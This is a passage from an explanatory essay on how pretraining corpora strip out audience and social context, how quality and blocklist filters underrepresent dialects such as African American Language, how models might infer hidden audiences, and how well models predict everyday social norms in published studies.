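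Apart from the effects of pipelines, the loss is also uneven because people spell out the setting when their readers don't know it. A novelist has to tell readers that two characters are sisters, but sisters texting each other don't need to mention it. So context tends to survive in writing for strangers and to be missing from conversations between people who are close. According to Leibo and colleagues, these are the conversations where appropriateness depends most on shared history. How far a model can reconstruct a missing audience from the remaining clues is a separate question.

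### What people chose not to say

Much of suiting speech to an audience consists of leaving things out. A corpus contains only what people said, so no pipeline could preserve what they left out.

Suppose 1,000 people notice that a colleague has put on weight, and 990 say nothing. Of the ten who comment, six say "You've filled out." A corpus with a perfect record of all ten remarks, labelled with speaker, listener and setting, would show that 60% of people in this situation say "You've filled out." The true figure is 0.6%. In symbols, where *u* is the remark and *c* the social context,

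P(u | c) = P(u | c, the person speaks) · P(the person speaks | c).

Text can at best supply the first term on the right. The second, here 1%, is what would tell a learner to keep quiet.

People withhold remarks that would be hurtful or out of place, so the speech missing from a corpus is disproportionately inappropriate, and the decision that it was inappropriate is missing too. Statisticians worry most about this kind of missing data, where values are missing because of what they are, as when people with very high incomes decline to state them. Collecting more text of the same kind doesn't help, because the same kinds of remarks are missing from it.

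Some of what people leave unsaid does reach the page indirectly. Diarists record what they nearly said, novelists report unspoken thoughts, and advice columnists tell readers not to mention someone's weight. In a web corpus, the closest thing to a direct record would be messages that people posted and then deleted, or that moderators took down. Dolma's pipeline discards both kinds. There are good reasons for this, including the privacy of the people who wrote them. Also, a model trained on these messages without any sign that they had been removed would only learn to write more of them.

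### Whose speech the filters remove

Filters also remove some communities' speech more often than others'. The best-known case is C4, whose developers dropped every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally made to keep a search engine from suggesting those words. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model trained on tweets to estimate which variety of English each page was in, and compared the corpus with and without the blocklist.

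| Variety of English | Share of its pages that the blocklist removed | Share of pages in the finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American Language (AAL) | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

In a sample of 100,000 pages excluded by the blocklist, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, and others dealt with medicine or law. Dodge and colleagues point out that how offensive a word is depends on who says it, but a blocklist matches only the word. It also makes no distinction between using a slur and quoting one to object to it. If a forum member quotes a slur to rebuke the person who used it, the blocklist removes the whole page, including the rebuke.

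*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) looked for African American Language (AAL) in 12 open corpora, several of them much newer than C4. AAL made up 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, 0.12% in Dolma, 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.007% in the first RedPajama. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only FineWeb's educational pages, the share was 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000.

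Even these figures are probably too high. Three native speakers of AAL with linguistics training checked a sample from C4. They found features of AAL in fewer than half the texts at every level of classifier confidence, and in only 23% at the highest level. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The classifier may also miss AAL in pages written mostly in another variety, so the true share is uncertain.

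Much of the AAL that does get into training corpora is unlike everyday speech. At least 12% of the documents that the classifier picked out in C4 shared substantial wording with hip hop lyrics. Annotators judged that 51% of the texts with AAL features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-made, and some were companies' marketing posts. Deas and colleagues note that pretraining gives the model no information about which register a text belongs to. A model that learns a dialect largely from song lyrics and adverts could easily mistake features of those registers for features of the dialect, and answer an AAL speaker's medical question in the style of a song lyric.

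Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters, and 13 were more likely to remove AAL than White Mainstream English, their name for the variety associated with White Americans. But among different kinds of AAL, 11 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of real conversation than lyrics or tweets. Few such transcripts are online, so better filters would solve only part of the problem.

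The annotators also rated whether each text was appropriate for a language model to produce. They agreed well about whether a text contained AAL features (κ = 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but hardly at all about appropriateness (κ = 0.19). Deas and colleagues attribute this to differences in personal perspective. The wording of the question may also have contributed, since "appropriate for a model to generate" doesn't specify the audience or occasion. The finding that 29% of the AAL texts in C4 were inappropriate therefore rests on judgments that varied among three annotators from the same community.

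Filters that score a page's "quality" have subtler effects. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter used for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, which scored web pages by their resemblance to books, Wikipedia and popular online articles. They ran it on articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Newspapers from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Opinion pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 percentage points lower, after allowing for topic and length. Writers use these words to address readers, so a filter of this kind would tilt a corpus away from text in which one person is visibly talking to another.

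Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters and found that nearly all of them kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, partly because companies' pages are short and repetitive. They had expected organisations' polished pages to do better. The filters that identify English showed a clearer bias. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of the low-scoring pages in their data mixed English with another language, so filters built for pages in one language probably also remove evidence of when bilingual people switch between languages.

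### Designing the corpus instead

Linguists who study variation usually decide which variety they want to describe and then sample from it, rather than gathering whatever text is available and cleaning it. Grieve and colleagues propose that developers do the same. They define a variety as a population of texts delimited by who produced them, in what situation and when, so "Scottish novels by women in the twentieth century" is one variety and "English" is a much larger one. A good corpus of English would then contain its dialects and registers in sensible proportions. They blame many of the models' failures on "varietal misalignment", a mismatch between the variety developers want to model and the one their corpus represents. They also suggest that enlarging a corpus helps only as long as it makes the corpus more varied.

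They acknowledge that balancing a corpus across varieties of English would have limits. Somebody would have to do the sociolinguistic research for each variety, and even a perfectly balanced corpus would still contain the racism in the language. Developers could give some varieties extra weight, but they would have to decide which ones deserve it.

Balancing a corpus corrects the proportions of different situations, but not the more basic problem that the corpus doesn't show which situation a given text came from. Even with a perfect sample of hospital conversations, a model couldn't tell who was being addressed when someone said "expired" unless the surrounding words indicated it. Balance would help most with varieties that are almost absent now, such as everyday spoken AAL, because a model cannot learn when people use a way of speaking that hardly appears in its training data.

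Myntti and colleagues came closest to testing this. They trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, some on a single register and others on a mixture. The model trained on the unsorted web corpus beat every model trained on just one of the nine main registers, and models trained on some chosen mixtures did better still. Opinion writing was surprisingly useful as training data, and news was surprisingly poor. When they added forum discussion, and then interviews and speeches, to their best mixtures, average scores fell, either because these registers do harm or because they left less room for better material.

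But the scores came from nine multiple-choice benchmarks on subjects such as school science, physical common sense and finishing a paragraph. Only one, SIQA, covers social situations, and scores on it rose by only about 3 percentage points at most during training. None tested whether a model could hold a conversation. A developer who chose training data by these results would cut back on forums and interviews, which are among the few places in a web corpus where people answer one another.

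## When a missing audience can be inferred from the words

Even a perfectly balanced corpus seldom states who was listening. A sceptic can turn this into an argument that no amount of text would teach a model to suit its speech to an audience:

1. Whether an utterance is appropriate depends on its social context.
2. A training corpus leaves out the social context.
3. A model cannot learn from a corpus what the corpus leaves out.

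Appropriateness depends on context by definition. The claim that a corpus leaves out this context is exaggerated, since novels, complaints and etiquette columns describe plenty of it, but it is fair for many ordinary messages. The weak point is the last premise, that context missing from the text cannot be inferred from it. One side of an overheard phone call gives reason to doubt this, because a listener can often tell within seconds whether the caller is talking to a toddler or to a bank, even though nobody has said so.

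### An octopus and a secret number

The argument adapts an older one about meaning. Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language, such as marks on a page, cannot learn its meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what people intend to communicate with it.

Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands. The octopus knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns. After listening for long enough, it cuts the cable and answers A in place of B. It manages small talk. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to when A wrote something similar. Then a bear chases A, and she asks what weapon she can build out of some sticks. The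 octopus can't help, because it has never learned what objects the word "stick" refers to.

The decent advice that today's chatbots give about bears doesn't refute Bender and Koller, who exempt systems whose training data adds something to the bare text, as post-training arguably does. The octopus's small talk matters more for appropriateness than its advice about bears. Bender and Koller accept that the octopus might keep up small talk, because such talk is mainly social and need not refer to anything in particular. But the octopus has only heard B talk to A, so if A's mother came on the line, it would have no idea how B speaks to a friend's mother. A web corpus, by contrast, contains exchanges between a great many pairs of people.

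Bender and Koller also consider the objection that text carries indirect evidence of what it is about. Their example is computer code, which often comes with tests that state what the code should return. They accept that a learner could use these tests, provided it could already recognise them as tests.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out mathematically how far such evidence could take a learner. Their learner can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always gets a correct answer. It can succeed in languages where an expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2+6" does in arithmetic. To represent the meaning of "2+6", the learner goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order until it reaches the first one with the same value, then uses that expression's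 position in the order as the meaning. Every other way of writing 8 leads to the same position and so gets the same meaning.

The learner can fail when values change with context. Merrill and colleagues describe programs that check whether a number *n* is smaller than a secret number *m*, which may be infinite. Suppose the learner tests many numbers up to 1,000, and the answer is always yes. Then *m* could be infinite, or it could be 1,001. However many larger numbers the learner tests, if the answer is always yes, it can't rule out a still larger finite *m*.

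"Expired" resembles the secret-number programs in that its suitability depends on context. But the proof is too narrow to establish the sceptic's case, because it requires the learner to be right in every context, whereas a tactful person only has to be right nearly always. If *n* has an upper limit, the learner can find *m* by repeated halving, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of a million. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural language, though they expect it to be harder, and they leave a probabilistic version of the problem open. Their set-up is also easier than real life in one respect, since the learner can see the context, which is the surrounding text, but the audience for a message may not appear in the text.

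### Why a text predictor gains from guessing

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows in a small experiment that a model can learn something its training data never states. Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. One kind believes a certain set of statements, another believes a different set, and the third believes everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements by a single author and doesn't indicate which kind of author wrote it.

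Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles. He then fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal activity after the fifth statement of an article, and it identified the kind of author in 98% of new articles. When he set the network's starting state to the average state for one kind of author, it wrote that author's statements 89% of the time.

The network wasn't trained to identify authors, but keeping track of the author helps it predict, because an author who has made five statements from one set will probably make a sixth from it. Andreas describes a similar result with real text. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. They found that a single unit in the network indicated whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and that fixing the unit's value made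 the network write praise or complaints. But an audience is usually less obvious in a text than a reviewer's attitude, which shows in nearly every sentence.

The general principle is easy to write down. Let *x* be a document and *c* the hidden context that shaped it. The probability of the document is an average over contexts, weighted by how common each one is:

p(x) = Σ_c p(c) · p(x | c).

Once a model has processed the opening of a document, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each context:

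p(c | x) = p(c) · p(x | c) / p(x).

The best prediction of the next word, *w*, is then another weighted average:

p(w | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · p(w | x, c).

The count of "expired" in the hospital corpus was a sum of the same form, but it could not show whether staff used the word with families. Here, though, *x* is a whole document, and all its words come from the same context. If "expired" often appears near "bed 6 is free" and rarely near "your father", the corpus contains that pattern even though no document has a label. A model that predicts text well has to reproduce that pattern, but it need not carry out the calculation explicitly if its predictions are much the same.

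Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used this formula to explain why a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continued "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". On their account, each pretraining document has a hidden concept, such as the typical order of facts in a short biography, and a model has to infer that concept to continue the document coherently. It infers the concept behind the examples in a prompt in the same way.

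Xie and colleagues prove that with enough examples the predictions become as good as possible if the true concept is distinguishable from its rivals. Roughly, the probabilities of the words in an example must differ enough, on average, between the true concept and any other to outweigh the confusion caused by the prompt's artificial format. They measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. If the difference is large enough, each further example shrinks the odds of every rival by some factor, and the rivals soon become negligible. The proof assumes that the model has learned the statistics of its training data perfectly, which no real model has, but they did find the predicted behaviour in small networks trained on artificial documents. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning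 and Activation Steering* (2025) builds its account of how prompts affect a model on the same sum over hidden concepts.

### A greeting, worked through

Suppose a corpus consists of replies to messages, 80% of them to friends and 20% to officials. People open with a casual greeting, "Hey", in 90% of replies to friends and 10% of replies to officials. With nothing else to go on, a model that has learned these statistics will greet casually with probability

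0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Now suppose that the message it is answering contains a case number, and that this is nine times likelier in messages from officials. Before the cue, the odds of a friend were 4 to 1. The cue divides them by nine, which makes them 4 to 9, so the probability of a friend falls to 4/13, or 31%. The probability of a casual greeting is now

0.31 × 0.9 + 0.69 × 0.1 ≈ 0.35.

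A second cue of the same strength, perhaps a job title under the signature, divides the odds by nine again.

| What the model has to go on | Probability that the reader is a friend | Probability of a casual greeting |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 80% | 74% |
| One cue | 31% | 35% |
| Two independent cues | 5% | 14% |
| A statement that the reader is an official | 0% | 10% |

Training rewards a model for using these cues. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next. A model that always gives "Hey" a probability of 74% has an average penalty of 0.83 bits per greeting, and one given the audience would average 0.47. So the sceptic's last premise is false whenever something in the text varies with the audience.

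The arithmetic is optimistic. The second cue counts in full only if it is independent of the first, but case numbers and job titles often come from the same office template, and then the second adds almost nothing. Rare audiences also require more evidence. If only 2% of the replies were to officials, the chance of a casual greeting would still be 78% after one cue and 40% after two. So when filters remove a community's speech from a corpus, the model has fewer examples to imitate and also needs stronger hints before it treats that community as a likely audience.

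Accurate prediction can also lead to impolite writing. With one cue, 35% is the right forecast of what people in the corpus would do. But an official may mind "Hey" much more than a friend minds "Hello", in which case a considerate writer who was this unsure would always write "Hello". The training penalty doesn't depend on how much a reader minds.

### Two worlds that produce the same corpus

Two worlds could produce text with no case numbers, job titles or other signs of who is reading. In the first, the audience determines the wording, exactly as before. In the second, writers ignore their audience and follow their own habits. 80% of them are casual and greet people with "Hey" 90% of the time, while the other 20% are formal and do so 10% of the time.

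| | Wording depends on the audience | Wording depends on the writer's habit |
|---|---|---|
| Casual greetings in the whole corpus | 74% | 74% |
| Casual greetings to friends | 90% | 74% |
| Casual greetings to officials | 10% | 74% |

Only the top row is visible in the corpus. Longer messages would not help either. In both worlds, casual greetings go with casual sign-offs in the same proportions, because each message comes from one group or the other. A model could learn that there are two groups of messages, as Andreas's network did with its authors, and could continue either kind accurately. But it could not learn whether the groups differ in their readers or their writers. If a user then asks for a letter to an official, the right answer depends on which world the corpus came from, and even a much larger corpus would not reveal that. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability.

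Human learners avoid the problem because they hear the same person talk to different people. Bell's newsreaders provided the same kind of evidence because each worked on two stations. Training pipelines tend to remove this evidence when they strip out usernames and shuffle one person's messages among millions of others. Developers could restore some of it by putting a source or author label before each document. A few texts that explicitly mention their audience would also help distinguish the two worlds.

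Real corpora are probably somewhere in between. Foxy Boston, the Californian teenager, left out "is" and "are" 1.75 times as often with the familiar interviewer as with the unfamiliar one. If such omissions were independent, four of them would be about as strong a clue as one case number, so weak cues can add up over a long text. But those rates are Foxy's own, and another speaker might leave the words out among close friends only as often as Foxy did with a stranger. A model that didn't know whose transcript it was reading could not tell a relaxed speaker who rarely drops these words from a guarded one who often does.

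### How much the words give away

Most tests of what models can infer from unlabelled text concern the writer, because researchers have approached the question as a threat to privacy. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested whether models could infer personal details from people's posts on public forums. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the test used 520 Reddit profiles and eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time. Human annotators had supplied the answers, so the score partly measures agreement with careful readers.

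Staab and colleagues withheld their data to protect the people in it, so later researchers have had to find substitutes. *SPARC* (2026) lists two, both written text. One covers more than 300,000 Reddit users, labeled by what they say about themselves. The other, SynthPAI, contains over 7,800 comments that language models wrote while playing invented people.

*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) looked inside a model, much as Andreas had done with his toy network, using text from all 300 of SynthPAI's invented authors. The model, from the Qwen family, keeps a running internal summary of the text it has processed. From a sample of 0.174% of that summary, a predictor estimated the author's age with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. The estimates were within five years for 48% of authors, compared with 24% for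 the median. This is good evidence that the model's summary contains some information about the writer even when no one has asked for it. But a language model playing a 60-year-old may include more clues to age than a real 60-year-old would, and information present inside a model does not necessarily affect what it writes.

Writers are poor judges of what their words reveal. In *Beyond PII* (2025), participants estimated which personal details a model could infer from a text. They were right over 60% of the time about location and relationship status, but did little better than guessing on most other attributes, and they usually failed to notice when a text revealed someone's occupation. So if a writer didn't mean to mention the setting, that is only weak evidence that the text hides it.

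These inferences rely on what is typical, and they fail with people who aren't. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on three pieces of writing whose authors' ages were known, chosen because their formality suggested the wrong age. The models misjudged the authors' ages with poorly calibrated confidence, and explaining their answers did not lead them to correct the mistake. Three texts are too few to estimate an error rate, but Bayes' rule would predict this weakness, because older people do often write more formally. A model that follows the general pattern will do well on average but misjudge a teenager who writes formally. People do this too, as when the Thai speakers in Beebe's study adapted to a listener's apparent ethnicity rather than her actual accent.

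Inferring the audience is a different task, and there is less evidence about it. In *Multimodal Conversation Structure Understanding*, Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2025) looked for audience design in 350,842 lines of television dialogue, mostly from sitcoms, by comparing scenes in which two characters talk alone with scenes in which others are listening. Words like "I've", "job" and "idiot" were more common in private talk, while "lovely" and "how's" were more common in front of others. They conclude that speech becomes more sociable and more of a performance when others are present.

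That may well be true, but their numbers barely support it. The highest-scoring word, "I've", scored 2.54 standard deviations, and comparing thousands of words would probably produce several scores of that size by chance. Some of the other distinctive words, such as "liver" and "Princeton", seem to come from the plots of *House M.D.*, a hospital drama set in Princeton. Scriptwriters also invented the lines, and a model rather than a person labelled who was listening in most scenes.

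The same researchers tested how well a model can identify the addressee of each line, using clips that people had annotated. Scores run up to 100 and combine the share of addressees the model found with the share of its answers that were right. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model several generations old, scored 36 from the transcript alone, 43 with still images and 68 with video and sound. The annotators, who had watched the clips, agreed with one another at a level of 93. Even the 68 overstates the model's ability, because the score fell to 16 when the researchers replaced the characters' names with letters. They suspect that the model had been relying on what it already knew about the shows.

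In one of their scenes, Penny thanks Leonard for wishing her a good time, turns to Amy, and asks "Are you ready?" She could ask this of anyone in the room, and only her turning away from Leonard, which the dialogue alone doesn't record, shows whom she means. To choose the right register, however, a model may not need to identify whether she is talking to Amy or Leonard. It needs to infer that she is talking to a friend, and nearly every line of her dialogue probably shows that.

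### Copying someone who could see more

A model that generates text by predicting what a person would write is imitating someone who knew who the reader was. Engineers face the same problem when they train a machine on recordings of an expert who had more information than the machine will have. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) established when such imitation can work.

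In one example, a learner has to pick up driving from drone footage of motorway traffic. The drivers could see the tail lights of the car in front, but the footage, shot from above, does not show them. In a simplified version with two possible actions, the human drivers always choose correctly. A learner that copies exactly how often they chose each action, given everything visible in the footage, is right only half the time.

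The tail light affected both the driver's choice and whether that choice was a good one. Zhang and colleagues prove that imitation is certain to match the expert's results if and only if the learner can observe facts that block every such link between choice and result. Their test uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Let X be the action, Y the result and Z a set of facts the learner can see. If X and Y are independent given Z once the arrows leaving X are deleted, the learner can safely copy P(X | Z). If the tail light had influenced the drivers but made no difference to which action was best, the learner could have ignored it.

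In correspondence, the reader plays the same role as the tail light, affecting both which greeting people choose and how it is received. With no cue to the reader, the imitator in the worked example says "Hey" to officials 74% of the time, while the people it learned from did so 10% of the time, even though its overall statistics match theirs perfectly. By contrast, if people sign off with "Best" to some colleagues and "Cheers" to others, and no colleague minds which, a model can copy the proportions without knowing who gets which.

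Zhang and colleagues prove that imitation is sometimes impossible by considering two worlds that would produce the same recordings, but where no single way of acting matches the expert in both. Nobody could tell from the recordings alone which way of acting is right. They also show that imitation is sometimes possible even when their condition fails, because the condition covers every world with a given pattern of causes, and the actual numbers in the data may rule out the worlds that would prevent imitation.

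The learner does not need the expert's own source of information if it has an equivalent one. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) extends the condition to several decisions in a row and illustrates it with a driver who reacts to car horns. In the example, the positions of the surrounding cars determine when the horns sound, so a learner without a microphone can still match the driver if its cameras show all of those cars. Without the side camera, the learner does no better than chance. Cues in a text can likewise replace the sight of the reader, but only to the extent that they carry the same information.

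Kumor and colleagues also found that a later decision can sometimes make an earlier mistake harmless. A chatbot can likewise recover from a clumsy opening if the user's reply shows who they are, but the opening can also make that reply harder to interpret.

### When a model's own words count as evidence

The model with no cue assigns an 80% probability to the reader being a friend. If it writes "Hey", it must then continue a text that begins with a casual greeting. In the corpus, a casual greeting was nine times as likely with friends, because the people who wrote it knew whom they were writing to. If the model treats its own greeting in the same way, the odds of a friend rise from 4:1 to 36:1, and the probability from 80% to 97%. But the greeting adds no information about the reader, because it came from the model's own guess.

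Suppose the reader is actually an official and replies with a case number. That cue should lower the probability that the reader is a friend from 80% to 31%. But the model's own casual phrase had already raised its estimate to 97%, so the cue only brings it back to 80%, and the model is as likely to be casual as it was at the beginning. Each further casual phrase it writes can cancel another cue from the reader.

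*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of error self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, and a model learns from records of the expert. When the model has to choose without being told where the prize is, it picks a box at random. It then predicts the prize with certainty, when the correct probability is a half, because whoever opened a box in its records found the prize there.

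The cure in principle is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which Ortega and colleagues write as do(a). An expert's choice *a* is evidence about the hidden fact θ, but a choice made in ignorance of θ is not:

p(θ | do(a)) = p(θ).

In practice this means counting only what other people write as evidence, not the model's own words. The model can still learn from the effects of its words, such as a cold reply. Ortega and colleagues add that the error is small when other cues make the hidden fact obvious. If the user has opened with "I am writing on behalf of the Ministry", a stray "Hey" from the model will barely change its estimate of who is reading.

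Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, measured how much damage the error can do. In their task, a learner repeatedly chooses among five levers, one of which is correct for the whole session. After each pull it gets a signal, sometimes false, of whether the lever was right. In many versions of the task, a learner trained only on recordings of an expert who knew the correct lever and usually pulled it picked a lever at random and kept pulling it. After 2,000 pulls it was still right only a fifth of the time, despite constant signals that it was wrong. Swamy and colleagues call this latching, and engineers had already seen it in self-driving systems that repeated their last steering or braking action.

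A learner that practised on its own choices matched the expert whenever the signals carried any information. Both learners used the same formula for the probability of each lever, except that the one that practised left out the term for its own past choices. For the other learner, a small change in how often the expert erred could turn success into failure. Experts who erred more often helped it, because their choices were weaker evidence and so misled it less. Likewise, a greeting misleads the model less when it is weaker evidence of the audience. If people wrote "Hey" to 60% of friends and 40% of officials, the model's own "Hey" would raise the probability of a friend only from 80% to 86%.

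In another experiment, simulated robots had to run at a target speed that only the expert knew. A learner trained only on recordings did worse when it was given a short history of recent events, even though the history should have helped it work out the target. This happened because the history included the learner's own earlier actions. A learner that practised and received corrections did not get worse with the history.

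In pretraining, the model learns from recordings of other people's writing, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. Ortega and colleagues explain why adding more recordings does not solve this problem. Suppose the model writes "Hey" where the recorded letter has "Dear Ms Okafor". The rest of that letter follows a formal greeting, so it no longer shows what should come next. Another letter in the corpus may begin with "Hey", but its writer was probably addressing a friend. The corpus has no letters in which a competent writer says "Hey" to an official by accident and has to recover, or at least none that a learner could pick out without knowing the audience. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered training such a learner from recordings alone an open problem.

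Swamy and colleagues' own method needs an expert available during training. The model writes something, the expert shows what they would have written at that point, and the model adjusts. Feedback on a model's own outputs, which developers supply after pretraining, resembles this more than pretraining does. Such feedback can help only if it depends on who the reader is. When Swamy and colleagues made the signal false exactly half the time, neither learner could find the right lever. Similarly, a chatbot couldn't learn to avoid "Hey" with officials if they were too polite to object to it.

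## Judging what is appropriate, from everyday norms to reclaimed slurs

A model that writes "Hey" to an official may know the norm but have misjudged the reader. Researchers test knowledge of norms separately by describing the situation in the question, so the model doesn't have to guess its audience. In these tests, recent models judge ordinary American manners better than most people do. The models tested on slurs, where the same word can be friendly from one speaker and hateful from another, do much worse.

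### Cursing in church, and 554 other scenarios

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, paired 37 everyday behaviours with 15 situations. The behaviours ranged from drinking water to fighting, and the situations included a job interview, a bus, a church and one's own room. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the resulting 555 scenarios on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The average rating for each scenario served as the norm.

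Seven of the behaviours are ways of speaking: arguing, cursing, mumbling, praying aloud, shouting, talking, and talking on the phone. They account for 105 scenarios, just under a fifth of the total. None of these scenarios specifies what is said, and few specify who is listening. "Cursing on a date" could mean muttering at a parking ticket or swearing at one's companion. So the study tests whether a kind of speech suits a place, which is a broader question than whether a sentence suits a particular person.

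The prompt asked each model to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated a scenario, and to estimate their average rating to two decimal places. It even explained that "writing on a bus" means writing while riding the bus, not on its surface. Strimling and colleagues asked five times per scenario and averaged the answers. They then calculated each model's mean absolute error,

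MAE = (1/N) Σ |p_i − h_i|,

where *p_i* is the model's estimate for scenario *i*, *h_i* is the human average, and *N* is the number of scenarios. Putting a participant's own ratings in place of *p_i* gives an error for that participant, so the researchers could count how many people each model beat.

| Model | R² | Mean error | People it beat | People it beat when limited to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
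| GPT-4.5 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | between 0.82 and 0.91 | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

R² is the share of the variation in the human averages that a model's estimates account for. GPT-5 had the highest R² but a larger error than GPT-4.5. This can happen because R² depends on how consistently the estimates rise and fall with the human averages, so a model that rated every scenario exactly one point too high would have a perfect R² and an error of 1.

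Older systems were far worse at questions about norms. In *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues wrote 12,383 such questions based on the school curriculum and found that earlier methods scored little better than guessing.

### Where the models went wrong

These are five of the ten scenarios where GPT-4.5's ratings were furthest from the human average. A minus sign means the model rated the behaviour less appropriate than people did.

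| Scenario | Human average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.70 | +0.13 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −1.51 | −4.08 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +1.54 | +2.18 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.96 | −2.75 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −4.86 | −5.74 |

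Strimling and colleagues suggest that people took "reading in church" to mean following hymns and prayers, while the low ratings from three of the models would fit someone reading a novel during the sermon. They also suggest that mumbling, though generally frowned on, is the most considerate way to talk in a cinema. They admit that these explanations are speculative. If they are right, the models got the norm more or less right but the scene wrong. The phrase "reading in church" doesn't specify what the person is reading, but people who have been to church can infer it from experience. So even these scenarios leave some context unstated, and some of the worst errors seem to come from what is missing.

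The models also tended to make the same mistakes. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) to 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Some correlation is inevitable because every model's error includes the same sampling noise from the human averages. But the typical standard error of those averages was 0.32 points, which would produce a correlation of only about 0.1. Most of the correlation therefore comes from mistakes the models share, so asking a second model is a weak check on the first.

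### Does the knowledge come from text alone?

Strimling and colleagues conclude that statistical learning from language alone can produce this knowledge, without any experience of places such as buses or churches. Their results are good evidence that the models have the knowledge, but weaker evidence of where it came from, because all four models were assistants that had gone through post-training. That stage probably supplied little of the detail, since few raters can have given feedback on cases as specific as doing a jigsaw puzzle in a lift. But it may have taught the models to turn what they had learned into sensible estimates. Putting the same questions to base models would help to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, but the study included none.

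The task may also have been easier than it looks. Its design comes from a 1974 study by the psychologists Richard Price and Dennis Bouffard, and the training data may include published ratings of this kind. A model that learned from such ratings would still have learned from text, but without working out norms from how people talk.

The comparison with people also favoured the models, because the models predicted an average while the participants gave their own opinions. Suppose half the participants give chewing gum in class a rating of 3 and the other half give it a 5. The average is 4, so every participant has an error of 1, even if they all know opinion is divided. A model that answers 4 has no error. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness mostly report what they think the shared norm is, which is plausible but hard to check from the ratings alone.

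A follow-up study, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), addressed this more directly by comparing six models with 320 people who also estimated the ratings. The original result holds, but in a more modest form. The models still clearly outperformed the average person, and hybrids of human and model estimates did better than the models.

### Ninety societies

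All of this concerns American norms. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling tested newer models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) against a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies (*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, 2026). The survey paired 15 behaviours with 10 situations, and participants rated each scenario from −2.5 to 2.5. The models estimated the average rating in each named society.

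The models made the societies look too similar, with estimates that varied between societies less than half as much as the real averages did. They were also poor at telling which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimated and real averages across societies was between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on the model. All four models also rated behaviour as less acceptable, on average, than the participants did.

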